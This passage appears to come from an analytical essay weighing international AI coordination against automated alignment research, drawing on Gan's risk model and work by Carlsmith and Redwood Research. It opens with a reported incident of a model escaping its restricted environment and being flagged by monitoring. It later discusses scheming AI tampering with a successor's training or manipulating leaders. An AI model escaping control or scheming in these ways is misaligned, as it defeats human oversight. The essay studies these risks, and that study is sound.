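AI monitoring played a part in OpenAI's September response. According to Business Today, the system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Before training resumed, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The summer pauses were less a result of AI monitoring than a way for both companies to get time to install more of it.

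There seems to be no public account of an AI forecaster, negotiator, mediator or treaty inspector helping to bring about the pauses, the letter, the accord or the talks with China. Most accounts of these events describe people reacting to incidents.

This silence is stronger evidence that AI didn't help if the public would probably have heard about such help. Suppose we start at even odds that an AI tool helped with a decision. Hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 17% if the public would hear about such help four times out of five, but only to about 44% if it would hear one time in five. OpenAI and Anthropic published explanations of their pauses, so the fact that they didn't mention AI help is fairly informative. Diplomats rarely explain how they prepared for a summit, and an official who asked a chatbot to compare two proposals might not think it worth mentioning.

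The events show that companies can pause for a few weeks, and governments can open talks, without any publicly known help from AI negotiators or treaty inspectors. They don't show whether such tools would have produced a stronger agreement, because nobody seems to have tried them. The measures also needed little verification, because each company could pause without checking on its rivals, the accord was voluntary, and neither country promised the other to stop training more capable models.

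## Does the order make either strategy available sooner or more safely?

Better coordination tools may not bring an international slowdown much closer, because good tools for one part of an agreement can't replace the other parts. AI for alignment research can help a little at a time, but it may also arrive too late if AI speeds up capabilities research first. Neither order is clearly safer, and each strategy makes the other more useful.

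### An agreement waits for its slowest part

Rival governments will slow down together only if they see the danger, agree on terms and can check that the terms are being kept. If forecasts they trust arrived in 2027, a workable deal in 2028 and adequate verification in 2031, the slowdown couldn't begin before 2031. Developing verification a year sooner would move that date to 2030, but developing the forecasts a year sooner wouldn't change it.

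An agreement by a particular date is therefore less likely than any one of its parts. If each of the three parts has a 70% chance of being ready by 2029, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is 34%. The real figure would probably be higher, since a convincing forecast might lead governments to pay for verification, but it couldn't be more than 70%.

Coordination doesn't need AI for every part. If human inspectors can verify a complete halt, as Scher and colleagues believe, governments wouldn't need to wait for an AI inspector. Carlsmith considers political will the first and most central bottleneck. If he is right, AI's early strength in forecasting could matter a lot, though leaders would need to trust its forecasts on the long-range questions where it has no track record.

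Other kinds of restraint need fewer partners. A company with a lead can use that time for safety work as soon as its managers see the danger. Domestic regulation needs a government willing to act, but the government can already force companies to comply. Carlsmith compares this to American aviation, where the regulator certifies planes without building them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps he proposes. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Global coordination would come last. Each step requires more people to agree than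 the one before, so a delay in the last step needn't hold up the first two.

The easier forms may not provide enough time, however. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. If Amodei is right, companies and governments could get much of the benefit before anyone builds a trustworthy AI inspector. But they probably need an international agreement if Lifland is right, and then it matters a great deal how long the slowest part of that agreement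 takes.

### Alignment research can help before it is complete

A method that makes the next model more honest is useful even if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith also expects that, before AI can do conceptual research, automated experiments will help people control AI they don't trust and gather evidence of danger.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how a company might build on partial help from AI. People and copies of the company's current AI agent would research how to align a slightly more capable agent, then combine their results to estimate the chance that the new agent is scheming. If the company judged the new agent safe enough, that agent would help align the next one, and people would hand over more of the work at each stage.

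This plan has demanding conditions. The first agent must not be scheming, and each new agent must be close enough to the last that the existing one can do the required research. A company that raced ahead might make the gap between agents too large. The plan also has its own bottleneck, because the company can't safely deploy the new agent until someone has judged all the evidence together. Faster experiments don't bring that decision forward if people still need six months to work out what the results imply.

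Alignment research is likely to give some help sooner than an international agreement, but it may take as long or longer to give all the help needed. Restraint can also come in small amounts, such as a company's two-week pause.

### If capabilities research speeds up first

AI can also do research that makes AI more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that this could lead to dangerous capabilities before there are safeguards against them.

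 The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* shows why the order matters with two invented futures:

- **Capabilities first:** In 2030 AI makes capabilities research ten times faster. Alignment research still depends on new ideas that are hard to check, and it speeds up only in 2032.
- **Alignment first:** In 2030 AI speeds up alignment research and helps solve some of its main problems. Capabilities research is held back by a shortage of computing power and speeds up only in 2032.

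If capabilities research speeds up first, it makes about 20 years of progress at the old rate in those two years, while alignment research makes two years of progress. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that capabilities research will speed up first in most areas, mainly because it gets clearer feedback.

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence that this has begun, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research. But a twofold change is much smaller than a tenfold one, and the same agents can run experiments in both fields.

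If capabilities research gets far ahead, both strategies could come too late. Alignment researchers might still be studying one generation of models while companies deployed the next. Governments might still be negotiating limits on training after existing models had become dangerous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that rapid progress could also push governments into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Whether coordination tools or alignment research comes first may therefore matter less than whether either comes before capabilities start advancing much faster.

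Slowing capabilities research might also slow alignment research, because more capable models give alignment researchers more realistic systems to study and better assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), although they oppose racing. If progress in alignment depends mostly on having such models, a pause would help less than it seems to. Amodei replies that current models are already "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Both claims could be partly right, since researchers might learn a lot from existing models for a year or two and then need better ones.

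### Is it safer to begin with restraint?

Using a weaker model is safer for either job, and the case for beginning with coordination tools is that weaker models may be enough for them. A weaker model is less able to take control, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that it is also less likely to be scheming. A forecasting service that runs on an existing model, for example, adds little danger of this kind. But an AI that invents verification hardware may need to be much more capable, and some alignment research can use existing models too.

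A second argument is Yudkowsky's worry that an AI doing alignment research must understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and must think in detail about how AI could escape control. An AI would need the same knowledge to deceive its overseers. An AI that studied only biology, for instance, would have less reason to acquire it.

Carlsmith agrees that this counts against automated alignment research, other things being equal. But companies already train frontier models on internet text that covers all these topics, and they would have to change their training substantially to keep the topics out. Alignment research would make a model engage with them much more, but he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

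Coordination tools need knowledge of many of the same subjects. An AI negotiator has to understand psychology and game theory, and an AI inspector has to understand computer security and the ways an AI developer might cheat. AI is already more persuasive than human experts in some experiments, so a scheming AI mediator could be dangerous even if it knew nothing about alignment. Carlsmith says AI used for restraint must itself be suitably safe.

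A scheming AI might tamper with the training of its successor if it were used for research, or influence a head of government if it were used as a mediator. Leaders can't easily repeat a negotiation the way researchers can repeat an experiment before relying on it, but they can take their time and get advice before they sign.

Restraint has dangers even if nobody uses AI to achieve it. Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. Without a neutral regulator, rival countries may be drawn toward a single joint project, or one country may use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. But an unrestrained race could concentrate power too, and a slowdown would give societies more time to prevent that. These dangers are much smaller when one company slows down and uses up its own lead than when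 a world authority controls all advanced AI.

### How each strategy makes the other more useful

Carlsmith treats the two strategies as complements. Automated alignment research reduces how much restraint is needed, but it still takes time, which restraint provides.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this relationship mathematically. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that is better than top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control, and that careful regulation could reduce that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a one-year pause at the start of the period.

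The model adds up the danger over time. A total danger of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to *H* = 1.386. For a year's pause to reduce the chance to 40%, each month of safety research must remove about 8.3% of the later danger that remains. After 12 months, 35.6% of the original danger is left, or 0.493. The AI already in use adds 0.018 during the pause, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

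What the company does with its computing power during the pause makes a large difference. In Gan's model, safety research runs at half its usual speed if all the computing power goes to customers, and at 2.16 times its usual speed if the computing power freed from capabilities research goes to safety. Applying the same formula to each case gives:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Risk after a one-year pause | Pause needed to reduce the risk to 10% |
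|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 57% | 76 months |
| Usual 5% for safety research | 40% | 33 months |
| Freed research computing power goes to safety | 15% | 14 months |

If AI then made each month of safety research twice as productive, the 14 months would fall to about seven. A country whose rival needs a year to catch up could pause for seven months on its own, but a 14-month pause would probably require the rival's cooperation. Better alignment research can therefore partly make up for missing coordination tools.

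These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model assumes that what researchers learn from one AI will keep protecting people from much more capable ones. If that assumption is wrong, even a long pause might achieve little. The starting risk is also disputed, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

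Gan also examines a company that spends a whole year on safety research and then repeats its original development plan. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so it needs only an eighth of it for capabilities research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. But customers get no service until the 30-month period ends, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

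A slowdown has a drawback even when it works, because people remain exposed to other dangers. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks unrelated to AI. By that measure, another year's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years. It would become harder once researchers had solved the easier problems.

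An agreement could also prevent the automated alignment research it was meant to make time for, if it banned all use of advanced AI. Carlsmith wants any agreement to leave researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on this research, because early advanced AI would have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful work from it despite its bad aims. They also say that AI companies haven't published detailed plans for automating alignment research, and that other problems would require a halt even if alignment were solved quickly.

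### What if there is no time left?

If nobody can arrange a longer slowdown, developers may consider "deferring" to AI, Redwood Research's term for having AIs do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Redwood thinks this is probably the best option when developers are rushed and can't get more time, but says that it would carry huge risks and that more time would be much better.

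Redwood Research would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of top human experts. These AIs might already run more than 30 times faster than people, so a faster model would save little time. If people need three months to check that deferring is safe, it hardly matters whether the AI's work then takes two days or two hours.

The hope is that the first AIs would be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. If they are, Redwood Research guesses that they would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because developers would have to rule out scheming and trust the AIs on questions where people can't check the answers.

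These AIs could also gain more time, for example by coordinating with foreign rivals or advocating new policies. Alignment research might then produce the first AI that both sides could trust to help with an agreement. Coordination could just as well come first and give researchers time to produce such an AI.

### Can people change the order?

Forethought suggests speeding up a useful application by building scaffolding for it and removing obstacles to its use, in addition to providing better data, better tests and reserved computing power.

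Which of these helps most depends on what is limiting the application. Better data could improve an AI negotiator, but it wouldn't persuade a government to let in an AI inspector. Alignment researchers could gain more from better tests, since their work often lacks clear feedback. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also suggests that they publish failed experiments, which AI could learn from, and write detailed research proposals so AI has less to invent.

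The post also proposes that companies use each new model only for safety research for its first month. If time horizons double every four months, a month's head start means AI that can handle tasks about 19% longer. This advantage is modest but would recur with every model. The company would give up a month of capabilities research with its best model each time, so it might need a rule that also binds its competitors.

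Forethought argues that people can usually speed up a helpful tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous one may require consensus, because if one company refuses to build something profitable, another can. This argument is a good reason for a small team to start work on neglected tools now. It is less persuasive for tools such as an AI inspector, which rival governments would have to accept.

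Speeding up useful tools might speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers this a small concern for negotiation tools, which contribute little to AI capabilities. They might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from capabilities research. Automated research is a larger concern, since an agent that runs alignment experiments well can probably run capabilities experiments too.

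Suppose a project brings automated alignment research forward by six months and an acceleration in capabilities forward by two months. Alignment research gains four months relative to capabilities, but negotiators have two fewer months to reach an agreement before the acceleration. The project could be worthwhile if those four months produce useful alignment research, but harmful if an agreement was the better hope. Forethought accepts that such drawbacks count against a project, and thinks whether they outweigh the benefits will vary from case to case.

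The effort could also be wasted. If a company would soon have built the same tool for profit, an outside team gains little by building it first, and a newer model may make the team's software obsolete within months. Forethought therefore favours applications that the market neglects and investments that outlast a single model, such as good datasets. Confidential monitoring is a good example of a neglected application. Tests of whether AI can judge conceptual alignment research may be both neglected and lasting, though companies have commercial reasons to improve AI's judgement in general.
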